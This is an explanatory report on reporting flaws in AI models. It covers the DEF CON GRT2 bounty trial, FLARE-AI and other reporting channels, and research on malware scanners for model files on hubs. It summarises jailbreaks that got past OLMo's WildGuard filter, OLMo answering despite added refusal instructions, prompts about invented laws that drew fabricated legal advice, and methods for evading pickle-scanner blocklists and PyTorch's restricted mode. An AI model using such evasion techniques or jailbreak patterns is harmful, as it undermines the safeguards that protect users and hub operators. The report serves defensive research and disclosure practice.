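- **Consistency:** whether a published test already covered the behaviour. Reports on untested ground were the easiest to get accepted, while a report that contradicted an existing test needed stronger proof.

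AI Village's *Strategies for GRT2 Participants* reduces this to the rule that a change to the documentation earned a bounty. Participants who disagreed with the panel could appeal to the organisers.

Most people used a website, run by the security start-up Dreadnode, that logged every prompt and answer. Unlike the researcher in the hiring example, reporters therefore couldn't hide the attempts in which the model had behaved well. Even so, spot checks found several submissions whose arguments did not match their data.

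### The first day's reports and a change of rules

Many participants submitted a single prompt that produced forbidden content, an approach that works in ordinary security research. The panel returned most submissions at the first stage of review, usually because they demonstrated a known type of failure without showing that it was systematic. AI Village's *Day 1 GRT2 Judging Recap and Notes* explains that one example was not enough because even a system that behaves properly 99% of the time fails, on average, about once in 100 attempts.

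After half a day of judging, the panel changed the rewards. A flaw that required a change to the card now earned $500, ten times the original bounty. A new $50 tier rewarded a single valid prompt that broke a promise in the card. The panel then reviewed all the reports again and paid more than 20 bounties, mostly for jailbreaks. Because participants could produce jailbreaks in bulk, the panel excluded jailbreaks from the $50 tier from then on, though a systematic jailbreak could still earn $500.

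The panel also began requiring reports in English because the judges had trouble grading answers in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That was reasonable for a weekend trial, but a permanent reporting channel with the same rule would miss flaws that appear only in other languages.

The two tiers helped at least one newcomer. In *Generative Red Team 2 Review*, Farley describes asking the panel on the first day what a model card was. That night he ran 20 prompts 25 times each and submitted the results at 3 a.m. The panel asked for more data, and Farley supplied more prompts with test results. After further revisions, the panel accepted the report and added a warning to the card that one way of altering prompts cut the refusal rate for malicious requests from a nominal 90% to 66–72%.

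Farley won $2,350, including a $1,000 prize for the best body of work. McGregor and colleagues, who describe him without naming him, believe he would have given up without the early $50 payments.

### One report, from submission to decision

The prize for the best single report went to Colin Shea-Blymyer, a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). In CSET's *How I Won DEF CON’s Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, he recalls that he began with a jailbreak and didn't understand how a flaw differed from a vulnerability. After an organiser pointed him to the paper by Cattell and colleagues, he concluded that the model card was the real target.

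The card didn't mention legal advice, and he remembered a lawyer who had got into trouble by using ChatGPT for research. He first tried to get answers from OLMo that agreed with common misconceptions about the law. This worked, but he had to read every answer closely to check that it was wrong. He then asked about laws that did not exist. In one prompt he posed as a lawyer with a case about food trucks and asked for a summary of Nevada's "AI Sanitation Bill". OLMo's answer included a bill number and a description of the contents. Any summary of an invented bill has to be false, so the panel could check these answers without knowing any Nevada law.

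Shea-Blymyer submitted eight such prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The panel replied that the report nearly qualified for the higher bounty but needed 20 different prompts. He wrote 12 more, mostly by changing the fictitious documents, and resubmitted. The panel accepted the report and added a statement to the card that the model may accidentally give professional advice and is not meant to replace qualified professionals.

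The report won because the model had failed in a whole class of uses. But the decision also depended heavily on a card written for the occasion. McGregor and colleagues mention that other Ai2 documentation, which the participants had not seen, already ruled out legal advice. Ai2 therefore learned little about its own policy from the winning report, though the report did show that OLMo would readily break that policy and that someone who read only the card would not have known the policy existed.

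### What the panel accepted and what changed

McGregor and colleagues don't say how many of the 200 reports the panel accepted. They put the total paid at $7,400, from a pool of $10,000. The *Hackers' Almanack*, which DEF CON published with the University of Chicago in February 2025, gives $7,850, shared among 48 people. Even the larger sum would cover only 15 bounties of $500, and the panel also paid many $50 bounties, so fewer than 15 reports must have earned the full amount.

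The vast majority of reports concerned the content filter. The hackers who took part mostly tried to get past the safeguards and obtain harmful answers. The organisers had also suggested looking for groups that existing tests overlook, such as the Māori, and for people whom the model treated worse than average, but the published accounts describe no accepted report of that kind. The trial is therefore much better evidence about handling jailbreaks than about handling complaints of bias, which are harder to settle.

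While processing the reports, the panel found that part of the problem came from how the organisers had connected the two models. When WildGuard flagged a request, the system sent it back to OLMo with added instructions to refuse, and OLMo sometimes answered anyway. A stricter set-up would have returned a fixed refusal instead. People who download an open-weight model can connect it to a different filter or to none, so a refusal rate on a model card holds only for the configuration that the developer tested.

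The immediate remedy was new wording in the card. McGregor and colleagues expected later versions of OLMo and WildGuard to benefit from the reports, but their paper contains no retest. They also question the habit of claiming that a model can do everything, then excluding uses one by one as people find problems. A developer could instead list the uses it has evidence are safe and treat all others as unsupported. McGregor and colleagues favour a mixture of the two approaches. A list of supported uses would have made Shea-Blymyer's report unnecessary, but OLMo would still have invented laws.

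### The labour behind 200 reports

McGregor and colleagues compare judging each report to a small peer review. The panel checked the simplest things first, gave a full review only to reports that passed, and wrote standard replies for common mistakes. Even so, CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) reports that the judges worked nonstop through the weekend. Volunteers helped participants revise their reports and argue their case, and staff from Dreadnode and Bugcrowd, a company that runs bounty programmes, kept the software running.

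Some work was unfinished at the end. Farley's last open report failed because he had left out the statistics and had no time to count the results. A first-time participant writes in AI Village's *A series of firsts!* that they spent most of the event on a universal jailbreak before realising that ordinary violations of the card would have been easier to find. The panel promised to look at some of their material after the conference.

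The judges also needed knowledge from outside computing, for example to decide whether a chemical formula was dangerous, and they consulted legal experts. Some answers were harmful only if the user had bad intentions, and others would be illegal or taboo in one culture and acceptable in another. McGregor and colleagues suspect that the judges coped partly because the hackers were so alike. They advise developers to prohibit any use they can't judge reports about, and to have the model refuse requests for it.

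Expertise doesn't settle how large a discrepancy must be to count, either. Shea-Blymyer asks whether a card should change if a model refuses 95% of toxic questions overall but only 90% of those about left-handed people. The rubric left that decision to the panel.

McGregor and colleagues recommend that future programmes include report templates, a way for reporters to label outputs as safe or unsafe, and a public list of successful reports. They also recommend filtering reporters by their past record, as Bugcrowd does for its commercial clients. This would reduce the workload, but it could disadvantage people harmed by a model. For example, a woman whose face appears in sexual images has probably never filed a report before, so a combined system would need another way for her to report the harm.

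### Limits of a trial with a willing vendor

Ai2 invited outsiders to report flaws in its model, and its staff spent two days in the room helping them write better reports. The uploader of a malicious or abusive model would do neither, and many ordinary uploaders lack the staff. The trial shows that a cooperative developer can turn some outsiders' reports into documentation changes within a weekend, but not what happens when a developer ignores the reports or disputes the idea of flaw reporting.

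The trial also tested little of the coordination in coordinated disclosure. There was one main vendor, and AI Village had promised to publish everything right after the event, so nobody had to negotiate an embargo or warn other developers whose models shared a flaw. McGregor and colleagues leave open what a vendor should disclose, when, and which flaws it must fix. They describe reporters negotiating with the panel, but no appeal decided by outside experts, so the most contentious part of the proposal remains untested.

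Nobody measured harm to users. McGregor and colleagues argue that the new warning about legal advice makes responsible users much less likely to repeat the mistakes of lawyers who submitted invented cases to courts. That is plausible for lawyers who read the model card, but McGregor and colleagues have no data on how many users read it.

### Cattell's criticism of red teaming and the third round

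The trial left the organisers convinced that red teaming alone would not secure AI. The almanack's chapter on the subject is titled "AI Red Teaming is Bullshit", though Cattell's signed piece in it is more measured. He argues that tests before release can't cover every input to a model, and that even the largest companies can't afford to build and maintain test sets for every use. Software developers also face unknown weaknesses, and they deal with them by accepting reports from outsiders after release. Cattell wants AI developers to do the same. He thinks security should make breaking a system "expensive and short lived", since preventing it entirely is impossible.

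He would keep red teaming as part of a developer's best efforts before release, but leave the details to the developer and put the firm requirements on the disclosure programme. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) makes a different criticism, that current practice concentrates on faults in individual models and neglects the organisations and people around them.

The DEF CON results support Cattell's point that outsiders find gaps in a developer's tests. They don't show that a disclosure programme prevents more harm than the same money spent on testing before release. His argument is also weaker for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because nobody can recall downloaded copies and finding a flaw before release therefore matters much more.

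*We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security* presents Cattell's argument at greater length and also criticises the DEF CON procedure. It concludes that judging reports against a model card "doesn't scale" if each company does it by hand. If a report shows that a standard test missed a whole subcategory, the test and the card need to change but the model does not. Another report may reveal a mistake in the test that also affected the model. The essay proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each tied to standard tests. Developers would tick the entries they support, and outsiders would earn bounties for finding errors in the tests. The essay calls for one more small trial first.

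AI Village planned a third round of the trial for DEF CON in August 2025. *Generative Red Team 3* explains that the second round, in 2024, had assumed the tests behind the model card were accurate, and that faulty tests had given false assurance. The reports had also come in formats that vendors found hard to use at scale. The third round would therefore offer bounties for gaps and errors in the tests of several models. In June 2026, AI Village's programme page still advertised an online version "in about a month" and showed no results from it. *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026) lists the 2024 round among the steps that led to FLARE-AI.

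## What a survey of twelve reporting channels found

To design FLARE-AI, Longpre and colleagues compared 12 existing systems for reporting problems with AI. They reviewed the forms between July 2025 and January 2026 and recorded what each one accepts, what it asks for, and what its operator does with a report. They also consulted 49 experts between June and August 2025 and showed them prototypes of the new form. The security researchers among them tested it on real flaws they had found earlier.

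Four of the 12 systems belong to AI developers. Three belong to the security bodies CERT/CC, CISA and MITRE. MITRE is a US non-profit that does research for the government. Mozilla runs 0DIN, which pays people who find flaws in AI systems and contacts the vendors. The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID), the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC are public collections of cases. The last is a framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) and has no public reporting form. In the table below, a hazard is a set of conditions that could lead to an incident.

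| Channel | Systems covered | What it accepts | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (via HackerOne) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI content report | Its own | Safety incidents | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI bounty (via Bugcrowd) | Its own | Vulnerabilities | 4 | 7 | No |
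| CERT/CC | Any | Vulnerabilities | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | Security incidents | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
| MITRE | Any | Incidents | 15 | 53 | No |
| AVID | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| 0DIN | Any | Vulnerabilities, hazards, some incidents | 9 | 10 | No |
| AI Incident Database | Any | All three | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | All three | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD framework | Any | All three | 7 | 29 | No |

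None of the 12 channels belongs to a model hub. Someone who finds a harmful model on Hugging Face can use one of the four developers' forms only if that developer made the model, and the organisations behind the other eight channels cannot remove it. The survey therefore provides little evidence about how well a hub's own reporting button works.

Many AI researchers did not know that the channels existed. Even those who did were unsure whether they could stay anonymous, whether they could publish, and who else would see the report. Only 3 of the 12 channels allow anonymity, and CERT/CC is one of them. CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process* explains that a reporter can open an account with CERT/CC under an unidentifiable name and email address and still take a limited part in the discussion.

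Nine channels offer a route to public disclosure, and eight have a process for sharing reports with other organisations. These are policies, and practice may fall well short of them. The eight include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI's bounty programme, yet Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that AI developers publish the reports they receive or share them with competitors. That leaves reporters to notify each organisation themselves. Zhu and colleagues estimate that telling a dozen organisations about one flaw could take a day or more of filling in forms.

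The forms have between 7 and 53 fields. Reporters told the researchers they wanted short forms, while recipients wanted enough detail to act on. Longer forms collect more information, but less efficiently. Google's covers 12 kinds of information in at most 12 fields, while MITRE's covers 19 kinds in 53. Most forms omit several useful details. A fault in Anthropic's Claude, for example, may depend on the version, the mode and whether the user reached it through the website or another company's product, but most forms record only the model's name. On a hub, the equivalent detail is the exact revision of the file, because the uploader can replace the file at any time. Only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already published the flaw or is about to, which recipients consider critical for deciding what to handle first.

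### When the evidence is illegal

Of the twelve channels surveyed, only the AI Incident Database gives reporters guidance on child sexual abuse material (CSAM), although Google directs researchers to a separate form for illegal content.

Longpre and colleagues describe these as strict-liability cases, meaning that a person can commit the offence without bad intent. Details vary between countries, but good practice in flaw reporting could break the law at almost every step. A researcher who tests whether an image model will produce such material may commit an offence if it does. Saving the image as proof is possession, and attaching it to a report sends it to someone else, who then possesses it too. Some of the experts thought that even a detailed written description might count as distribution. Researchers therefore cannot collect the statistical evidence that the DEF CON judges wanted, with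 20 different prompts and a success rate for each.

The child-safety experts recommended two reports. The first, containing the full evidence, would go only to a body equipped to receive it, such as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) in the United States or the Internet Watch Foundation in Britain. The second, without images or prompts and perhaps without any free text, would identify the model that carried the risk to others.

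FLARE-AI adopted the first half of this advice. It directs the reporter to the authorities and does not let the report continue through the normal process. This protects both the reporter and the recipients, but the hub hosting the model receives no report through FLARE-AI and depends on the authorities to pass on a warning. The sanitised second report would have given the hub that warning directly.

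### How the FLARE-AI form works

The form has eight steps and begins with three yes/no questions:

- Has the flaw already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve CSAM, real or synthetic?

If the answer to the CSAM question is yes, the form stops and shows the guidance. The guidance also appears if the reporter later selects a related category, such as harm to children, because people classify these cases differently. The answers to the other two questions sort the report into four types (real-world incidents, security incidents, vulnerabilities and hazards) and determine which questions follow. For example, questions about an attacker's methods appear only if malicious use is plausible.

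Six fields are compulsory: an identifier for the reporter, the system, the type of flaw, a description, the kinds of impact, and the time. Contact details are optional. Reporters with more information can fill in up to 30 fields, including steps to reproduce the flaw, test statistics, the people affected and any plans to publish. After the reporter selects a system, the form displays links to the policies that may apply to it. The designers changed the label for this part from "policy violations" to "potential policy violations" because the original sounded as if the reporter were admitting wrongdoing.

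The result is a file in JSON, a plain-text format that labels each piece of information so software can recognise it. A second version, JSON-LD, adds links between the items, for instance from a model to the company that makes it. Software can convert the report into the layout that CERT/CC, AVID or another recipient already uses, so nobody has to retype it.

In the last step, FLARE-AI suggests sending the report to the developers of any model named in it, to CERT/CC if it describes a security vulnerability, and to incident databases if harm has occurred. The reporter can change the list of recipients, or download the file and send it privately. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy. The tool would thus deliver reports, as the coordination centre proposed in 2025 was meant to, but nobody would set embargoes or settle disputes.

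### Reporting a model file with malware

Suppose a researcher opens a model from Hugging Face on an isolated computer and discovers that its pickle file downloads a program that steals passwords. The researcher answers no to harm, because they know of no victims, yes to malicious use and no to CSAM. In the report, they name the repository and the revision, and explain what the file does. Giving the file's address is safer than attaching working malware to a message with several recipients.

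Hugging Face is the most important recipient of the report, which should not be sent to the uploader. FLARE-AI's automatic list contains established developers and other organisations, so an anonymous attacker is unlikely to be on it. A reporter should still check the list in case the malware is in a copy of a well-known company's model.

The form would also suggest CERT/CC, which receives FLARE-AI reports through its case-handling platform, VINCE. According to Carnegie Mellon University, staff from CERT/CC and the university's AI Security Incident Response Team review each report and, if warranted, arrange disclosure with the affected vendors. They would have little to arrange for an ordinary malicious pickle file, but they would be far more useful if the file exploited an unknown weakness in a loading library that many vendors use.

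Researchers can also write directly to the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), though its *Vulnerability Reporting Form* accepts only one attachment of up to 10 MB, much smaller than most language models. According to a notice on the same page, CISA scheduled a new platform, VINCE-NT, for 17 September 2026, and after 17 November anyone who wants CISA to act on a vulnerability has to report it there. CERT/CC still accepts reports through the old platform, and Carnegie Mellon mentions only that platform in connection with FLARE-AI, so the promise of a single submission may already have an exception.

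If a company had opened the file and lost its passwords, the answer about harm would be yes. The company could then also use CISA's incident form or share the attack with MITRE.

### Reporting a tool that undresses people

Suppose a Space on Hugging Face removes the clothes from people in photographs. A woman learns that a colleague has used it on her holiday pictures and sent the results around the office. She answers yes to harm and yes to malicious use. If she was an adult in the pictures, she answers no to the CSAM question and continues. She names the Space, selects psychological harm, and finds harassment among the subcategories.

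Hugging Face can again do the most of any recipient, because it can take down the Space. An incident database can record the case. CERT/CC can contribute little, since the tool is working as its maker intended. *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) treats misuse as also a security incident if a hosted model was supposed to refuse the request. A Space built to undress people has no such safeguard. But if it secretly passes the photographs to a commercial image model that should have refused, the company behind that model has a security problem and needs the report too.

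The opening questions include no equivalent stop for sexual images of adults. The woman, or whoever reports for her, has to know not to upload the pictures as evidence, since that may spread them further. She probably also wants the existing copies removed from her colleagues' phones and any websites, which a flaw report doesn't do.

If she was 15 in the photographs, the form stops at the first step and directs her to the authorities. FLARE-AI sends no report to the hub, even though the Space is the same and removing it is arguably more urgent.

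A record in an incident database is a weak substitute for a report to the hub. In September 2026 the front page of the AI Incident Database, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed a case in which a Florida man allegedly made and distributed sexual images of a former neighbour. The entry relied on a local news story about his arrest. Its headline refers only to "AI nudification tools", and a hub would need the tool's name to check whether it was hosting the tool.

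### FLARE-AI since its launch

FLARE-AI went online on 1 July 2026 as a demonstration. Longpre and colleagues describe commitments from several organisations to connect to it, but Zhu and colleagues wrote in the launch announcement that only "a few organizations" were receiving reports so far. Only CERT/CC has publicly described its platform's connection. Hugging Face helped develop the tool, but Zhu and colleagues do not confirm in the announcement that the company receives reports. A reporter in either example may therefore still have to download the file and send it to the hub.

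Neither the announcement nor Carnegie Mellon University gives the number of reports filed, and the developers have published no measure of the tool's effect. Trial sessions with security researchers revealed confusing terms and missing "unknown" options, which the developers corrected. These changes should make the form easier to use, but they don't show that more flaws reach the right people or get fixed sooner. Longpre and colleagues leave those questions to future research. They chose not to store reports, which protects reporters and avoids creating a collection of unpatched weaknesses for attackers to steal. That choice will also make the tool's effect harder to measure, because the recipients will hold most of the data.

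If a reporting channel becomes popular, it could generate more reports than its recipients can easily handle. *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (Knight, 2026), an article in WIRED, gives no usage figures but cites concerns from Rumman Chowdhury, who heads the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence. She warns that such schemes can attract a large number of reports, many of them trivial, and that they need credible and authoritative organisations behind them. The DEF CON panel needed a whole weekend for 200 reports about one model. A tool that sends each report to ten organisations could create ten times the reading, unless they agree on who examines it first. Security researchers who tested the prototype also worried about near-duplicates and suggested software to recognise reports whose prompts differ only slightly.

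FLARE-AI's most serious limitation for open hubs is that it doesn't yet handle flaws that spread through fine-tuning, shared training data or other links between systems. If Hugging Face removes the undressing Space, the model behind it may still have dozens of altered copies under other names, and a FLARE-AI report has no built-in way to trace them. Longpre and colleagues name this as future work.

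Their advisers also came mainly from North America and Europe. Fourteen of the 49 were academics and nine worked for AI developers, while Thorn, the only specialist child-safety organisation, had one person on the list. No group on the list represented adults whose images have been abused. Such a group might well have asked for a warning about uploading the pictures.

### The other channels in 2026

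FLARE-AI entered a field that already had many organisations. At a May 2026 workshop held by the US standards agency NIST, McGregor counted more than 100 that collect or share related information, from vulnerability databases to child-safety groups. McGregor directs the organisation behind the AI Incident Database and contributed to FLARE-AI. He argued that security information is commercially the easiest kind to share, since companies can work together on it to make their products safer. Information about accidents and malfunctions is harder to share, because a record that would help engineers could also help someone sue.

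Existing arrangements largely follow that pattern. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for developers of the most advanced models, has a mandate to set up secure channels for sharing information. Its *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists three subjects: vulnerabilities such as jailbreaks, threats to the models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. The list does not include bias or sexual images of private individuals. The forum takes no part in mandatory incident reporting, and at the NIST workshop it warned against sharing schemes that accidentally trigger legal reporting duties.

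MITRE's scheme, which began in October 2024, also focuses on attacks. An organisation that submits an incident gains access to anonymised data about other organisations' incidents, according to IT Brew's *MITRE debuts AI incident-sharing initiative*. MITRE compares the scheme to an aviation safety database it also runs. Christina Liaghati of MITRE told IT Brew that the form had few required fields to encourage submissions, but it has 15, more than any other form in the survey except CISA's. Cunningham and Dotter (2026), in *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry*, report monthly updates and more than 20 new case studies in ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. They do not say how many incidents organisations have shared, so it is hard to tell whether the offer of data is attracting submissions.

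The US government's efforts have moved slowly. In January 2025, CISA published a playbook explaining how its partners can share information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, and what it does with that information (CISA, 2025). Participation is voluntary, so it depends heavily on whether companies feel legally safe. According to the think tank FDD (2026), the 2015 law that protects companies sharing cyber threat information depended on short extensions at the start of 2026, and the latest, in a House spending package, would run to 30 September. A new federal council for discussing threats to critical infrastructure lacks the liability protection its predecessor offered, as Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* points out.

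The White House's 2025 AI Action Plan called for an AI information-sharing and analysis centre. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the plan gave the task to Homeland Security, the national cyber director's office and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In February 2026 a CISA official described the project as an "ongoing policy dialogue" and could not give a completion date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Because the planned centre would share information about security threats, it would probably help more with the malicious pickle than with the undressing tool.

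The public collections cover ethical harms much better. McGregor said the AI Incident Database had 6,173 reports by May 2026, after eight years of work. Anyone can submit a report, and human editors review each one. Several reports may concern the same event, and the database's numbering of separate incidents had reached 1,697 by September. The OECD runs a monitor of incidents and hazards, and published its common reporting framework in February 2025. Longpre and colleagues found that some governments, including that of the Netherlands, were already using the framework to share information internally. These collections are good for spotting trends, but they mostly record harm after it has happened, and their operators have no authority over the systems involved.

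The European Union has gone further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents to the authorities, under Article 73 of its AI Act. FLARE-AI does not produce reports in the format that European regulators need, although some recipients could forward its reports to them. The requirement also works only if the authorities can identify the provider, which they cannot do when the provider is an anonymous account on a hub.

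In the United States, a bill introduced in June 2026 would create a public counterpart to FLARE-AI. The House Science Committee's *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act* would have NIST set up a voluntary programme and a national database for "AI vulnerabilities, failures, and other flaws". Knight reports that members of the FLARE-AI team advised on the bill, and its backing could supply some of the authority that Chowdhury considers necessary. NIST's *AI Incident Management* sets out two workstreams for the agency's own incident response, one for cyberattacks on AI and another for misuse and malfunctions, with an emphasis on national security and public safety. A tool that undresses private individuals would belong in the second workstream but may not be a high priority.

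## Tests of the malware scanners that hubs share

Every reporting channel depends on someone noticing a problem. Hubs rely mostly on automatic scanners to detect malware, because nobody could inspect millions of uploads by hand. Several companies and open-source projects contribute to the defences on Hugging Face. Since 2025, five research teams have tested such tools.

### Replacing pickle

Hugging Face released safetensors, its data-only file format, in September 2022. It then commissioned a security audit jointly with EleutherAI and Stability AI, which also publish open models. The security company Trail of Bits spent two weeks on the audit, according to its *SafeTensors* (2023), and all three clients received the report, *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* by Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues (2023). EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default*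 explains that the results allowed the three organisations to move towards making safetensors the default format for saved models. Sharing the audit made sense because all three relied on the same code, but it was a short review of one library and did not cover the other programs that people use to load models.

Pickle, the older and riskier format, has been slow to disappear. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) tracked Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 downloads a month and found that 44.9% still contained a pickle file in March 2025. About 21% of models existed only as pickle, including 29 of the 100 most downloaded.

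Repositories with pickle files had about 2.1 billion downloads a month. Around 1.7 billion of these were from repositories that also offered a safetensors copy, so many users may have taken the safer version. Uploaders often keep the pickle copy for compatibility. Kellas and colleagues also found that some people who fine-tuned a model released as safetensors added a small pickle file with their training settings.

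### Who scans what

Hugging Face checks pickle files mainly with PickleScan, an open-source project that Matthieu Maitre started in partnership with Microsoft. Hugging Face already had a similar internal program and joined the project. PickleScan reads the instructions in a pickle file without running them and lists the functions they would call. Hugging Face also runs ClamAV, a general antivirus program, and has agreements with three outside companies.

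| Defence | Who runs it | What it checks | What the user sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | Hugging Face | Functions that a pickle file would call | A list of functions, with suspicious ones highlighted |
| ClamAV | Hugging Face | Every uploaded file, for known malware | A verdict such as "No issue" |
| Guardian | Protect AI | Model files, for a catalogue of threats specific to each format | A verdict and a description of any threat |
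| JFrog's scanner | JFrog | Model files, including code embedded in them | A verdict and details |
| VirusTotal | VirusTotal, which Google owns | Files, with dozens of antivirus programs | How many programs raised an alarm |
| Model signing | The publisher signs and the user verifies | Whether anyone has changed the files since the publisher signed them | The signer's identity, if the user runs the check |

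Hugging Face gives each file a single label based on the most severe scanner result. If no scanner finds anything, the label is "Safe".

Model signing protects against tampering and doesn't involve the scanners. The Open Source Security Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation, supports a shared tool for it. The publisher computes a digital fingerprint of each file and signs the list of fingerprints, so anyone who downloads the model can check that the files still match. This would reveal an altered copy of a well-known company's model that an attacker passed off as the original. It would not stop someone from signing their own malware, and anyone who fine-tunes a model has to sign the new version separately. The five research teams tested scanners and loading tools, so their results don't show how much signing helps.

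### When the label was wrong

According to Digregorio and colleagues, Hugging Face was the only one of five major hubs with documented scanning of uploads in 2025. They tested this scanning with the six weaknesses they had found in Keras and Skops. Hugging Face introduced Skops, a tool for saving traditional machine-learning models, in 2022, and the tool's developers describe it as secure. With the hub's permission, the researchers uploaded a working attack for each weakness several weeks after the weaknesses became public, which gave the scanner makers some time to react.

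Three of the six files received the label "Unsafe" and two received "Safe". The sixth never got a label, because JFrog's scanner left it in a queue even after the researchers uploaded it again.

Both of the files labelled "Safe" were in the Skops format, which none of the scanners supported. JFrog's verdict was "not a model" and Protect AI's was "No issue", so the combined label was "Safe" even though no scanner had checked the files. A label such as "not scanned" would have been more accurate.

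Using the most severe verdict helped in one case, where only Protect AI detected the attack. But the same rule also spreads false alarms, and two harmless Keras models with a small piece of custom code were labelled "Unsafe". ClamAV found nothing in any of the files, as the researchers expected of a general antivirus program. PickleScan detected none of the six attacks, although one was a pickle file. Eleven uploads are too few to estimate a detection rate, but they show that a file can be labelled "Safe" without having been checked.

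Users may well read too much into the word "safe". Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, most of them specialists in machine learning or AI. Their average comfort with running code that loads someone else's Keras model rose from 4.5 out of 10 with Keras's "safe mode" off to 7.8 with it on. The number who worried about the model running arbitrary code fell from 44 to 8, although three of the six weaknesses were in that mode or bypassed it. Thirty-nine said they would feel more comfortable with a model from a hub that uses scanners.

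The researchers recruited respondents through social media and professional contacts, so the exact percentages may not hold more widely. But the same people's answers changed a lot between the two Keras settings, even though the code was nearly identical.

### Blocklists and allowlists

A blocklist names functions that a model file should not call. PickleScan and ModelScan, a free scanner from Protect AI, rely mainly on such lists. Hugging Face's version of PickleScan also has a list of functions known to be harmless and leaves users to judge any function on neither list.

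Blocklists miss new attacks because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched Python's built-in libraries and three popular add-ons and found 133 functions that an attacker could misuse in place of the banned ones. Protect AI's online scanner, the best of the four tested, missed 89% of these functions, and the others missed nearly all. Liu and colleagues also tried 22 ways of packaging a malicious pickle, and 19 got past every scanner.

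An attacker can get past a blocklist with a single dangerous function that its maintainers overlooked. Attackers can also test their files on the free scanners before uploading them. Longer lists help only up to a point, because harmless models use many of the same functions.

An allowlist, by contrast, permits only functions on a list of trusted ones. PyTorch's restricted loading mode, the default since version 2.6, uses one. An allowlist can stop an attack that nobody has foreseen, but it also refuses harmless models that need a function that isn't on the list.

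Kellas and colleagues collected 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models to compare the two approaches. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, later tried more tools on the same files. The table combines their results. Kellas and colleagues built PickleBall, a loading tool, and Ali and Case built ModelShield, a scanner, so each team was partly evaluating its own work.

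| Tool | Method | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Blocklist | 75 | 16 |
| PickleScan | Blocklist | 79 | 16 |
| ModelAudit | Checks files for known dangers | 82 | 91 |
| PyTorch restricted mode | One allowlist for all models | 84 | 95 |
| PickleBall | A separate allowlist for each library | 84 | 51 |
| ModelTracer | Runs the model, looks for a few suspicious actions | 44 | 0 |
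| ModelShield | Runs the model, looks for harmful sequences of actions | 47 | 0 |

PyTorch's mode caught all the malware but refused 37.7% of the harmless models. It refused all 95 harmless models from four libraries, including a widely used one for recognising objects in images. Every harmless model from the other 12 libraries loaded normally.

How much an allowlist disrupts users therefore depends heavily on which models they use. In a broader sample of 1,426 popular pickle-only repositories, Kellas and colleagues found that 15.4% contained a model that PyTorch's allowlist mode would refuse. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) ran the same mode on 3,000 popular text-generation models, and it refused only 1.8%.

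People may also turn off a protection that breaks their models. The maintainers of flair, a text-analysis library, switched off PyTorch's restricted mode so that their own models would load. One of those models has over a million downloads. Its users must rely instead on Hugging Face's scanner, which marks some of the model's functions as suspicious. Kellas and colleagues concluded that the model was harmless, but only after reviewing its operations and the library's source code by hand. Few users could do that, and Liu and colleagues warn that people who see many false alarms eventually stop reading them.

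PickleBall analyzes each library's source code to identify which functions its models need. It loaded 44 more harmless models than PyTorch's restricted mode and still blocked every malicious file. About one in five harmless models still failed to work, and the researchers had to edit the code of 5 of the 16 libraries before the analysis would run properly.

### Attacks that need more than a model file

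Pradhan and colleagues designed three attacks that depend on something besides the model, such as an extra package that the victim installs. For each attack, they made 1,000 malicious models by altering popular harmless ones. The free versions of PickleScan and ModelScan detected none of the 3,000 malicious models. Fickling, the scanner from Trail of Bits, flagged all of them, but it also flagged 2,834 of 3,000 harmless models, so its alarms barely distinguished malicious models from harmless ones.

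PyTorch's restricted mode stopped every model in two of the three groups, but only 39 of 1,000 in the third. Pradhan and colleagues believe this is the first attack to get past that mode. This matters because the mode uses an allowlist, which is supposed to be the stricter defence.

A few samples were uploaded to Hugging Face. JFrog, Protect AI, ClamAV and VirusTotal detected none of the three basic attacks. Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan marked two of them as suspicious because they used functions that were not on its list of harmless functions.

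The danger to a careful user is smaller than these figures suggest. The victim must install or download something extra and, for two of the attacks, also switch off PyTorch's protection. The instructions for some legitimate models include both steps, but only 31 of the 3,000 most-liked text-generation repositories included the usual file that lists packages to install. The experiment tested what happens after a victim follows the instructions, not how many people would follow them.

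### How the makers responded

The researchers reported many of these weaknesses privately. Protect AI accepted some of the reports from Liu and colleagues, upgraded its online scanner and paid them $6,000. More than 40 of their reports were still waiting for review when they published. The PickleScan maintainers and NVIDIA also acknowledged the findings. Keras closed one of the packaging routes in version 3.9.0, while the developers of TorchServe, a tool for running PyTorch models on servers, considered another an intentional feature.

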